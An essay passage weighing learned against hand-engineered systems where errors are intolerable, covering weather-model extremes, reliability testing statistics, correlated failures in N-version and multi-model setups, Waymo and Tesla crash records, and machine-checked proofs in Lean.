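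The best way to find out whether learned models can exceed the extremes in their training data is to remove extremes from that data. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment in which the learned model FourCastNet forecast tropical cyclones much better when its training data included them. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes a similar test of a rainfall generator, whose designers withheld 96 extreme storm windows, including Hurricane Harvey. The paper says it is still an open question whether learned models in general can exceed the extremes they were trained on.

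### Wind, storms and rain

Temperature is the easiest case, since it varies smoothly and provides large samples. For wind, Van Velthoven and colleagues found that one learned ensemble beat the physics ensemble at every margin and lead time they tested. Two others also beat it, except on the most extreme records at longer lead times, and the smallest was worse throughout. Neither this study nor the one by Wessel and colleagues tested rain, and each covered only one year.

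The two methods differ more sharply on tropical cyclones. The learned model is better at forecasting where a storm will go but worse at forecasting how strong it will be, and evacuation decisions depend on both. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested FGN, the learned model behind WeatherNext 2, on 41 storms from 2025. For about 90% of them, FGN gave a higher probability than the physics ensemble to the places where the storm actually went. But FGN tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble stayed closer to the reference values.

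The training data may partly explain the weak forecasts, because ERA5 underestimates the peak winds of cyclones. FGN's developers trained it further on ECMWF's operational analyses, which contain stronger winds, but its forecasts were still too weak.

### The physics that learned models still use

Learned models have replaced physics models in only one part of forecasting. Their main training data, ERA5, and the analyses that most of them start from both come partly from a physics model. Beucler and colleagues describe newer systems such as GraphDOP and Aardvark Weather that aim to forecast directly from observations, but even these use observational products that incorporate physical modelling. If the physics models got worse, the learned models' data and starting conditions would get worse too.

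Zhang and colleagues suggest also using physics to add simulated extremes to the training data. This resembles TabPFN's training on invented tables, except that a weather simulator is based on known physical laws. A learned model could then train on heatwaves that have never happened, although it would also learn any mistakes the simulator makes about them.

For climate projections, this may be the only option. There are no observations of how the atmosphere behaves at greenhouse gas levels higher than those recorded so far, and Beucler and colleagues think it is infeasible to learn the response from observations alone.

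## When errors are intolerable

The choice between the weather models HRES and Aurora depended on how much worse a missed heat record is than a false alarm, and the two models broke even when a miss was only about 3.3 times as bad. In an aircraft or a reactor, a failure can be many thousands of times as bad as a false alarm, so the system that does better on almost every case can be the wrong one to use.

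### Error-intolerance as a matter of cost

Suppose a system refuses a share r of its cases and fails on a share p. Refusing means doing something safe but unhelpful, such as stopping or calling a person, and costs c. A failure costs K. The expected cost per case is

r·c + p·K

In these terms, a domain is error-intolerant when K is so much larger than c that the second term largely determines which system is better.

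In an invented example, a learned system handles every case and fails once in 100,000. An engineered one refuses 5% of cases and fails once in 10 million. If a refusal costs 1, the learned system costs K/100,000 per case and the engineered one 0.05 + K/10,000,000. The two are equal when

K = 0.05/(10⁻⁵ − 10⁻⁷) ≈ 5,050

The engineered system is better if a failure is more than about 5,000 times as bad as a refusal, even though it handles only 95% of cases successfully and the learned system handles 99.999%.

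Combining the two systems may work better than using either alone. If the learned system handles the cases that the engineered one refuses, no case is left unhandled, and the failure rate is 0.05 × 10⁻⁵ + 10⁻⁷, or 6 in 10 million. The combination is better than the learned system at any K, and better than the engineered system unless a failure is at least as bad as 100,000 refusals. But this calculation assumes that the learned system does as well on the refused cases as on the rest, which is optimistic if the engineered system refuses the unusual ones.

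Some real systems can refuse to handle a case without much harm. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), describe railway signals around Gothenburg that turned red if the two programs controlling them disagreed. Software that keeps an aircraft stable in flight has no such safe fallback, so it has to meet the required failure rate across all cases, without refusing any.

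Error-intolerance is different from a need for high accuracy, robustness or safety. Accuracy is the share of cases a system gets right. George Pappas, who chaired the committee that wrote the National Academies report, says in the National Academies' *Making Machine Learning Safer in High Stakes Settings* that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97%, while safety-critical systems need error rates around 10⁻⁹. Robustness means that performance holds up when conditions change, but a robust system can still be wrong one time in twenty. Safety concerns harm to people and property, so a program with many harmless bugs can be safe, and a payment system can be error-intolerant without endangering anyone.

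### How much testing a failure rate takes

If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, testers need enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small.

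| Claimed failure rate | Failure-free testing needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 demands | 3,000 demands |
| 1 in 100,000 cases (the learned system above) | 300,000 cases |
| 1 in 10 million cases (the engineered system above) | 30 million cases |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years |

A thousand copies running in parallel would still need 340 years to test the last claim. These figures also assume no failures during the test. One failure raises the requirement to about 4.7/p. A system that only just meets its target has a 5% chance of passing the zero-failure test, and one ten times better than required still fails it about a quarter of the time.

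Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain why regulators ask for failure rates as low as one per billion hours in airliner systems. Across a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, that rate gives about a 10% chance that a given type of system will cause at least one catastrophic failure, and each aircraft has many such systems.

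Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a stricter target of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A single unit that met this target would run for 1.1 million years on average before failing. With 10,000 units running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average. They also asked whether engineers could predict reliability from their progress in removing bugs. In one program from an earlier experiment, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If later fixes kept helping at the fitted rate, the program would need 23 fixes to meet the target, and finding the last bug would take 340,000 years of running. Across the six programs in that experiment, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

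Debugging has diminishing returns because the bugs that cause the most failures tend to show up first. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system in which the average time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold while total testing time grew nearly 12-fold. If this relationship is treated as a power law, the exponent is about 0.53, so making the average time to failure ten times longer would take about 80 times as much testing. They also calculate that someone who has watched a program run for t hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it only a 50% chance of running another t hours without failing.

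Some error-intolerant systems are easier to test. *Assessing the risk due to software faults* (Bertolino and Strigini, 1998) considers a reactor's emergency shutdown system that has to act twice a year for 30 years. If its failure rate is one in 1,000 demands, it has a 94% chance of working all 60 times, and 3,000 realistic tests are enough to support that failure rate. A learned system could be tested the same way, though whether 94% is acceptable is a separate question.

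Cheap compute also helps with testing. A simulator that runs 1,000 times faster than real time on each of 10,000 machines can cover 3 billion hours in less than two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that faster computers have made very extensive simulated testing feasible, but point out that the test setup then becomes the source of doubt. More simulated hours won't reduce a 1% chance that the simulator leaves out some dangerous situation.

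### Why redundant versions don't multiply reliability

Engineers often build very reliable hardware by duplicating less reliable parts. Three programs that vote on each answer could do the same for software if they failed independently. The vote goes wrong only if at least two programs fail on the same input. If each program fails with probability p, the chance of this is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in a trillion when p is one in a million. At one run per second, as in Butler and Finelli's example, the risk of failure per hour would be about one in 100 million, compared with 0.36% for a single program.

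Knight and Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. After each program had passed 200 tests, Knight and Leveson ran them all on a million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a trusted version. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, and eight failed together on two of those. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) puts the number of inputs with shared failures expected under independence at 127.

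Some of the shared mistakes were easy to make. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by computing the angle at one of them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the second possibility. Littlewood and Strigini's general explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

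Students wrote the programs, which were short, and supporters of redundant software criticised the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused these critics of misstating what the experiment had done. A new version of the experiment supports the original finding. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same task to AI coding agents using 23 models, each in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the initial tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected.

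Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. The task was to determine whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, but these agents calculated the circle that passes through all three. When the points are nearly in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them. The mistake occurred across different languages and with agents from different companies.

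Voting still reduced failures by a factor of about three. Single programs failed an average of 387 times per million inputs, compared with 131 times for groups of three, averaged across all possible groups. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have averaged about 0.3 failures per million inputs, a reduction by a factor of more than 1,000.

Language models that answer questions directly also share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models were both wrong on a four-choice test, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models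 shared more of their errors. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that even three copies of a Claude model misjudged a teammate together 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. This matters for the bitter lesson because running more models is one of the easiest ways to use more compute.

Testing also cannot show that failures are independent at the level required. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure. Engineers who then assumed independence would estimate the risk of joint failure at 3 in 10 billion per hour, over 300 times too low.

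### What a power law would imply

If error falls as C^(−g), where C is compute, cutting it tenfold takes 10^(1/g) times as much compute. For the unconstrained molecular network, with an exponent of 0.142, that is about 11 million times as much. If the compute that a fixed budget buys doubles every 1.7 years, reaching that level would take about 40 years. For eSEN, with an exponent of 0.403, a tenfold cut takes about 300 times as much compute, which the same budget would buy in about 14 years.

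Domains that can't tolerate errors may need many tenfold cuts in the error rate. According to the National Academies report, deep learning reduced the error rate on ImageNet from 26% to under 3%, which is slightly less than one tenfold cut. Getting from 3% to one in a billion would take seven and a half more. If error falls with compute at an exponent of 0.142, that would require about 10⁵³ times as much compute.

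This is an illustration, not a forecast, because those exponents describe average loss rather than failure rate. Suppose a prediction fails if it is off by more than 1. A model that is always off by 0.02 never fails. A second model is off by 100 in one case in 100,000 and by 0.01 in the rest. Its average error is about 0.011, just over half the first model's, even though it is the only one that fails.

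The failure rate can also fall much faster than the loss. If errors follow a bell curve and a failure is an error of more than three standard deviations, the system fails about once in 370 cases. Halving every error puts the same limit at six standard deviations, and failures drop to about one in 500 million. At an exponent of 0.142, halving the errors takes only about 130 times as much compute. But if large errors are more common than in a bell curve, and their probability falls only with the square of their size, halving every error reduces failures from one in 370 to one in 1,480.

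The shape of the tail therefore matters more than the exponent, but measuring that shape at an error rate of one in a billion takes billions of cases. A published scaling curve can't show whether a learned system will become reliable enough.

### Engineered software can't pass the test either

Butler and Finelli, like Littlewood and Strigini, were writing about software designed by hand. Nobody tests a new flight controller for 3 billion hours. *Design for Validation* recounts that when the British aviation authority certified the Airbus A320, its head of avionics, Brian Perry, admitted that the authority could not establish the software's reliability "to a fully verifiable level". The airliner requirement of one failure per billion hours officially excluded software faults, and the certification standard set no numerical failure rate for software because its writers trusted none of the available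 methods for estimating one. A critic who rejects a learned system only because no test can confirm its failure rate should also reject most engineered systems.

What engineered software can offer is a reason to think it has no dangerous faults at all. Bertolino and Strigini set out how this helps. Let P be the probability that a program is free of such faults, and let p be its failure rate per run if it isn't. The chance that it survives T runs is

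P + (1 − P)·(1 − p)^T

The second term shrinks towards zero as T grows, but the first doesn't. They give the example of a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights in its lifetime. If it fails on average once in 10 million flights, there is only a 70% chance of no failure in all those flights. A justified 90% confidence that the program has no dangerous faults gives at least a 90% chance of no failure, however many flights there are.

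Such confidence is plausible only in some cases. Bertolino and Strigini suggest a very simple program that compares a sensor reading with a threshold, or a narrow class of failures that engineers have ruled out by proof. Even a correct proof applies only to a description of the program and its surroundings, and that description may be inaccurate. Such confidence is harder to justify for large programs. The Space Shuttle's software was first delivered with a bug that had more than a 1% chance of causing a timing error at startup, and the guidance system of the Ariane 5 rocket had a fault that was certain to destroy the mission.

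Engineers can also point to the record of similar designs. If all n systems built with a method have succeeded, and nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. That is useful evidence but far from certainty, and it counts only if the new system resembles the old ones.

They conclude that combining all this evidence supports somewhat stronger claims than testing alone, but not claims several orders of magnitude stronger. Looking back in 2011, they still found little hard evidence that recommended practices deliver the claimed failure rates. Nobody collected figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. So for complex software, a rate such as one failure in a billion hours is a target, not a measurement. I think the evidence justifies more trust in simple engineered components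 than in learned ones, but not the exact failure rates.

Commercial jets have a reassuring safety record, but it took decades of flying to build. A learned system could earn a record the same way if people accepted the risk in the meantime, as they are now doing with self-driving cars. Changing the system makes this harder. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bug fix can introduce a new and worse bug, so testers have to rebuild confidence after each fix. Retraining a network can change all of its parameters at once, which makes its earlier record an even weaker guide to its safety.

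### What learned components lack

The National Academies report says current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards. An ordinary component has a written specification, but a learned one has training examples, which can never cover every input. Nobody knows how to write down precisely what it means for an image to contain a car, so there is no full specification for checking a network that recognizes cars. Methods that prove limited properties of networks don't yet scale to the largest ones.

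Training also tends to sacrifice rare cases for common ones, because it minimises average loss. The report proposes dividing a system's operating conditions into scenarios, such as a car turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and setting a separate accuracy target for each. Developers would then collect more data for the scenarios where errors do the most harm. This only covers dangers that people can list in advance, so the report also recommends giving each learned component a novelty detector, which raises an alarm when an input is too unfamiliar to handle reliably.

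With a good novelty detector, a learned system could refuse cases, as the engineered system in the example does. But these detectors are usually learned too, and according to the report, nobody can check before deployment whether the novel cases used to test them resemble the ones that will come up in use.

The 3/p rule also applies to the detector. The detector would have to catch 99% of the learned system's failures to reduce them from one in 100,000 cases to one in 10 million. To show that it does, engineers would need to test it on about 300 failures, and it would have to catch them all. At one failure per 100,000 cases, collecting 300 takes 30 million cases, as many as testing the final claim directly. Engineers can save time by provoking failures, but then they have to assume that those failures are typical.

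A simple engineered monitor avoids some of this testing. The computer scientists Bev Littlewood and John Rushby analysed systems in which a complex channel works alongside one simple enough to be free of faults. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as pure arithmetic. The chance that both channels fail on a given demand is at most the complex channel's failure rate multiplied by the probability that the simple one has any faults. If 300,000 tests support a failure rate of one in 100,000 for a learned system, and engineers have good reason to be 99% sure that its monitor is faultless, the combined rate is at most one in 10 million. Unlike voting, this doesn't require the channels to fail independently, because a faultless monitor never fails.

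The monitor works only if it can recognise danger by simple means and has a safe action to take. A reactor's monitor can compare a temperature with a limit and shut the reactor down, but a car's monitor may have to identify a pedestrian, which usually takes a learned component.

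## Automated driving

Among domains where errors are intolerable, driving has the most public evidence on learned systems. Alphabet's Waymo runs driverless taxis in several US cities, and its published crash record covers 271 million miles. Its driving software combines learned and hand-engineered parts. Rivals that want to rely on a single neural network have driven far fewer miles without human supervision.

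### From hand-written rules to one network

Early systems divided driving into stages. One program located nearby cars and pedestrians, another predicted where they would go, and others planned a path and worked the controls. Programmers decided which information each stage passed to the next, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, says in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* that no such list of variables is enough for good driving.

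At the other extreme, one network turns camera images directly into steering and acceleration. Tesla replaced its older code with a network of this kind. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, gives the example of a large puddle that a car can avoid only by entering the oncoming lane. A person can see at once that the lane is clear, but the trade-off is hard to write as a rule. In remarks quoted in qwagrox's *Introduction*, Elluswamy also places the design on the right side of the bitter lesson. According to notes published by captaincaptain on a 2025 talk by Elluswamy, the network has to reduce about 2 billion input tokens to two outputs. The notes list safety guarantees among the main unsolved challenges.

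Wayve, a British company, also trains a single large model for the whole task and cites the bitter lesson in support. But its diagram includes a "safety expert sub-system", and Understanding AI could find no details of how that works.

Waymo is in between. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three learned modules. One quickly combines data from cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distances with lasers. A slower one, based on Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside an open lane. The third uses their outputs to predict what other road users will do and to propose a path. Training is end to end, so it uses errors in the final decision to adjust all three modules, but the system also outputs a list of objects and road features that engineers can check.

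A separate layer then checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo doesn't publish the checks, but a simple one could use the distance a car needs to stop:

d = vρ + v²/(2b)

Here v is the speed, ρ the reaction time and b the braking deceleration. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of half a second and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about 22 metres to stop. The formula is exact enough, but it is useless if the car hasn't detected the pedestrian. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the layer itself "AI-based". The layer is therefore not the simple, faultless monitor in Littlewood and Rushby's calculation, and it may make some of the same mistakes as the driver.

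### How much data end-to-end training needs

The best-known theoretical argument for modules came from Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Amnon Shashua of Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. In 2016 they showed that for some tasks, end-to-end training needs exponentially more examples than training on meaningful intermediate steps.

Suppose a car's correct action depends on ten yes-or-no facts, such as whether a light is red and whether someone is crossing. These facts can combine in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, ways. A learner that sees only the final action and treats every combination as unrelated needs examples of all of them. If people label the ten facts separately and supply the rule for choosing an action from them, the learner needs only enough examples to recognise each fact.

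The result shows that the problem can arise, but not that it arises in driving, because a real network doesn't treat every combination as unrelated. Networks trained end to end now drive on public roads, which suggests that the gap is smaller than the worst case. But their developers have also found ways to reduce the need for driving data. Waymo keeps intermediate outputs, starts one module from a pretrained model with broad knowledge of the world, and practises in simulation. Tesla relies more on volume. Its customers' cars can provide 500 years of driving a day, according to captaincaptain's notes, but most of it is boring, so Tesla has to pick out the unusual moments.

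According to a forum discussion, *AI in Tesla's FSD/Robottaxi and Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"*, Shashua has also framed the choice in terms of bias and variance. Bias is the error that remains because a design can't represent the best behaviour, and variance is the error from learning on limited data. Hand-designed modules tend to add bias and reduce variance. More data reduces only variance, so a defender of the bitter lesson would expect the modules to become a handicap eventually. How soon that happens depends on how much data is available on rare, dangerous cases.

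### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's *From the road* (2026) reports that in 220 million driverless miles to March 2026, the company's cars had 94% fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers would have had. Waymo has since extended the record to 271.3 million miles, to June, and now reports a 95% reduction. The counts below follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences.

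| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from people | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |

Because the count is only three, the true reduction in serious crashes could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%, allowing for chance in that count alone, which is still very large.

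The expected figures are based on police crash records and estimated mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the districts where its taxis drive most. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because crashes involve 1.8 vehicles on average and counting each crash once would make human drivers look much safer than they are. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of these crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. They do not make this correction for serious crashes.

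The result depends heavily on San Francisco, which accounts for more than half of the 58 expected serious crashes. Its benchmark is 0.39 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.10 in Phoenix. But even if San Francisco's streets were no more dangerous than Phoenix's, the overall reduction would be about 91%.

### Independent checks and objections

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by US insurers, did its own analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Companies have to report even trivial bumps, so the researchers read the crash descriptions and kept only crashes that an ordinary driver would probably report to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers. Their injury crash rate was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own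 figure.

The results varied by city, with 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent judgements about which crashes are reportable may explain some of the variation.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also objects that robotaxis often drive empty, so a crash has fewer people to injure. Waymo replies that airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer for injuries in general, but it doesn't establish exactly how much of the 95% comes from empty seats.

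The human average also includes drunk and tired drivers, and older cars. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so researchers can't easily calculate a crash rate for them. They can account for the age of the cars. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than vehicles in general and 90% fewer than recent models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the difference.

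### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than serious injuries. In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated that automated cars would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate is no higher than that of human drivers. The figure comes from applying the 3/p rule to the US rate at the time, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, roughly the rate in 2024, the requirement falls to 250 million miles.

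Waymo's mileage has now passed the lower figure, but the calculation allows for no deaths at all. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately, because it considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result. Its category of serious crashes includes deaths, so at most three of the crashes it counted were fatal. If its cars were exactly as deadly as the national average, about 3.3 deaths would be expected over this distance, and the chance of a record at least this good would be:

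| Deaths observed | Chance at the human rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4% |
| 1 or fewer | 16% |
| 2 or fewer | 37% |
| 3 or fewer | 59% |

Even one death would leave the question unresolved. The national death rate also includes rural roads and freeways. If the rate for human drivers on Waymo's streets is half the national rate, the required distance doubles to 500 million miles.

Waymo seems to prevent 95% of serious crashes overall. To show that it prevents the same share of deaths, its cars would need to drive 5 billion miles without a death. At their recent pace of about 4 million miles a week, that would take 24 years. The software would change many times before then, and Waymo already pools results from many releases to get enough miles.

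Waymo researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is encouraging, but the test covers only fatal crashes that people caused, and a learned system may cause them in different ways.

### Tesla's shorter record

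Tesla's first robotaxi safety report covers 3.1 million driverless miles from January to October 2026. According to TecnoAndroid's *Robotaxi Tesla* (2026), no one was injured, and Tesla estimates that human drivers would have had 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance. If that estimate is right, drivers with the human crash rate would have about a 1 in 9,000 chance of having no injury crashes.

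However, the miles may be unusually easy. AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed* (2026) notes that they exclude trips with a safety monitor on board, and that the driverless service keeps to low-speed streets and parking lots. Tesla decides where to remove the monitor, and presumably starts where it trusts the software most. The record is also far too short to assess the rate of serious crashes. At Waymo's benchmark rate for human drivers, 3.1 million miles would produce only 0.65 serious crashes on average, so an average driver would have a better than even chance of having none.

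Earlier figures made Tesla look much worse, but they may include many crashes too minor for a person to report. Fortune (2026) reported 14 crashes in about 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000. The IIHS researchers judged that only 22% of the crashes that self-driving companies reported were serious enough for a person to report. If the same share applied to Tesla, it would have had one such crash every 260,000 miles, close to the US average of one police-reported crashed vehicle every 300,000.

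Tesla announced in December that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles. But Kothari points out in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the total may include supervised driving.

### The school-bus problem

Crash rates leave out dangerous behaviour that hasn't hurt anyone yet. Waymo cars in Austin and Atlanta repeatedly passed stopped school buses whose red lights were flashing, and in late 2025 Waymo updated the software to stop this. In November 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix had worked, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo finished installing the update, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query into whether Waymo's software fix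 stopped its* (2026).

In one of these cases, in January 2026, the car stopped for the bus and queried a remote assistant about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to investigators cited in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Referring an unusual case to a person is safe only when that person answers correctly. The rule against passing a stopped school bus is simple to write down, and Waymo's monitor checks paths against traffic laws, but a correct rule can't prevent a violation when the system has the wrong facts.

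### Does the record support the bitter lesson?

Waymo's shift from many specialised components to a few large models supports the bitter lesson. Waymo made the change because it found that data did better than "brittle human priors" at determining what matters. Sutton describes a similar shift in speech recognition and computer vision. Learned driving also works well enough to show that large networks can be used where errors are intolerable.

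But Waymo's record can't show that general methods are enough on their own, because its cars also use detailed maps, intermediate outputs that people chose and a separate safety check. Srikanth Thirumalai, a Waymo vice president, says in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) that pure end-to-end systems didn't meet the company's safety standard. His statement is useful evidence because Waymo tried these systems and has good reason to want a simpler one. But Waymo also has a commercial reason to say this, as Axios points out, because stricter safety standards would favour the company with the longest record. Crash rates for the same cars with and without the safety check would be much better evidence, but Waymo hasn't published them.

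Comparing Waymo with Tesla doesn't isolate the effect of the design either. Tesla's robotaxis have no lidar, and the companies also differ in their data, the streets they drive on and how cautiously they expand. If Tesla's cars crashed more, the cause could be poor vision rather than the lack of engineered checks. Using lidar is also consistent with the bitter lesson, since it gives a learner more information without building in rules for driving.

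Traffic laws are a better test. People know a speed limit exactly, just as they know the symmetry of a molecule. But Elluswamy's puddle example shows that good drivers sometimes cross a line they would normally stay behind. An engineered check that never allows this will occasionally block the best action. If the check allows exceptions, it needs a way to recognise them, which probably has to be learned.

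### Is "safer than people" a low standard?

A road death rate of 1.2 per 100 million miles is about 300 deaths per billion hours at an average of 25 mph. The target for airliners is one catastrophic failure per billion hours. The comparison is rough, because the road figure includes deaths from every cause and the aviation target applies to a single system. But a car that was 95% safer than human drivers would still have about 15 deaths per billion hours.

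Ten-mile drives in the US result in an average of about 0.12 deaths per million trips, close to the 0.11 per million flights on commercial jets. Flying is still far safer per mile because flights cover much more distance.

A looser standard makes sense for cars because people will drive if robotaxis don't. Waymo cites a RAND model in which releasing cars only slightly safer than people prevents more harm than waiting years for much better ones. The same reasoning does far less to justify a looser standard for a learned flight controller, because the engineered system it would replace already fails very rarely.

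## Mathematics, where a proof decides

A mathematical claim needs stronger evidence than a claim about road safety. Waymo has driven 271 million miles to show that its cars rarely have serious crashes, and nobody asks it to show that they never will. But someone who claims that a fact holds for every whole number has to prove that there are no exceptions.

### A conjecture that passed every test

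The Mertens conjecture, from the nineteenth century, is about a running total to which each whole number n contributes a term μ(n). The term is 0 if a square larger than 1, such as 4 or 9, divides n. Otherwise it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. For the numbers 1 to 10 the terms are 1, −1, −1, 0, −1, 1, −1, 0, 0 and 1, so the total M(10) is −1. The conjecture was that

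|M(x)| < √x

for every whole number x above 1. Computers have checked every x up to 10¹⁶ and found no exception, but the conjecture is false. In 1985 the mathematicians Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele proved that exceptions exist, without finding one.

The Mertens conjecture implies the Riemann hypothesis, a famous statement about how prime numbers are distributed. Someone who trusted the tests of the conjecture could therefore have "proved" the hypothesis long ago, but the argument would have been invalid.

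A proof covers every case at once. For example, the sum of two odd numbers is always even because (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1) for any whole numbers a and b. A language model's confidence in an answer is only as reliable as its record on similar questions, and a passed test covers only the cases that someone tried. By the 3/p rule, three million random trials without an exception give 95% confidence that exceptions make up less than one case in a million. But nobody can draw a number at random from all whole numbers with equal probability, so this guarantee covers only a finite range, and even there it allows exceptions.

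### How a learned prover works

Lean is a programming language for writing theorems and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. A small part of it, the kernel, does the checking. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows how a learned prover would work with Lean, using the simple theorem that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1.

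1. A person or a model writes the theorem in Lean and leaves a placeholder where the proof will go.
2. The prover, usually a language model, proposes a step. Suppose it proposes rewriting the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)².
3. Lean checks the step. The product multiplies out to x³ + x² − x − 1, which is a different expression, so Lean returns an error.
4. The search goes on. The prover tries (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepts it. All that remains is to show that a square times a non-negative number is non-negative. On a harder theorem there are many unfinished attempts, and a learned estimate of which are most promising can guide the search, as in AlphaZero.
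5. When nothing remains to prove, the kernel checks the complete proof.
6. Training makes the steps that led to accepted proofs more probable, and the improved prover moves on to harder theorems.

The prover in this loop can be wrong nearly all the time. Suppose each attempt is valid with probability p, and the checker accepts every valid proof but also accepts an invalid one with probability f. The share of accepted proofs that are invalid is

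(1 − p)f/(p + (1 − p)f)

If one in a million attempted proofs is valid and the checker wrongly accepts 1% of the invalid ones, 99.99% of the accepted proofs are invalid. A sound checker accepts no invalid proofs, however bad the prover is. At that success rate, three million independent attempts give a 95% chance of at least one valid proof, and the failures waste only compute.

A proof checked in Lean settles a question only if the checker is sound and the theorem stated in Lean is the one people meant. It is easy to state the wrong theorem. For example, Lean's subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 is 0, and a formula copied from a textbook can change its meaning.

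### Practising without human proofs

Formal proofs used to be a clear case of scarce data. Writing them was "excruciatingly tedious" until very recently (Cook, 2026, *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*), so people had written far too few to train a strong prover by imitation.

DeepMind's AlphaProof got around this in 2024. A language model produced most of its practice problems by translating ordinary mathematics problems into Lean, without proofs. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove them and trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. Even a mistranslated problem was useful practice, because it was a precise statement that AlphaProof could try to settle. The translation has to be faithful only when someone wants that particular theorem proved.

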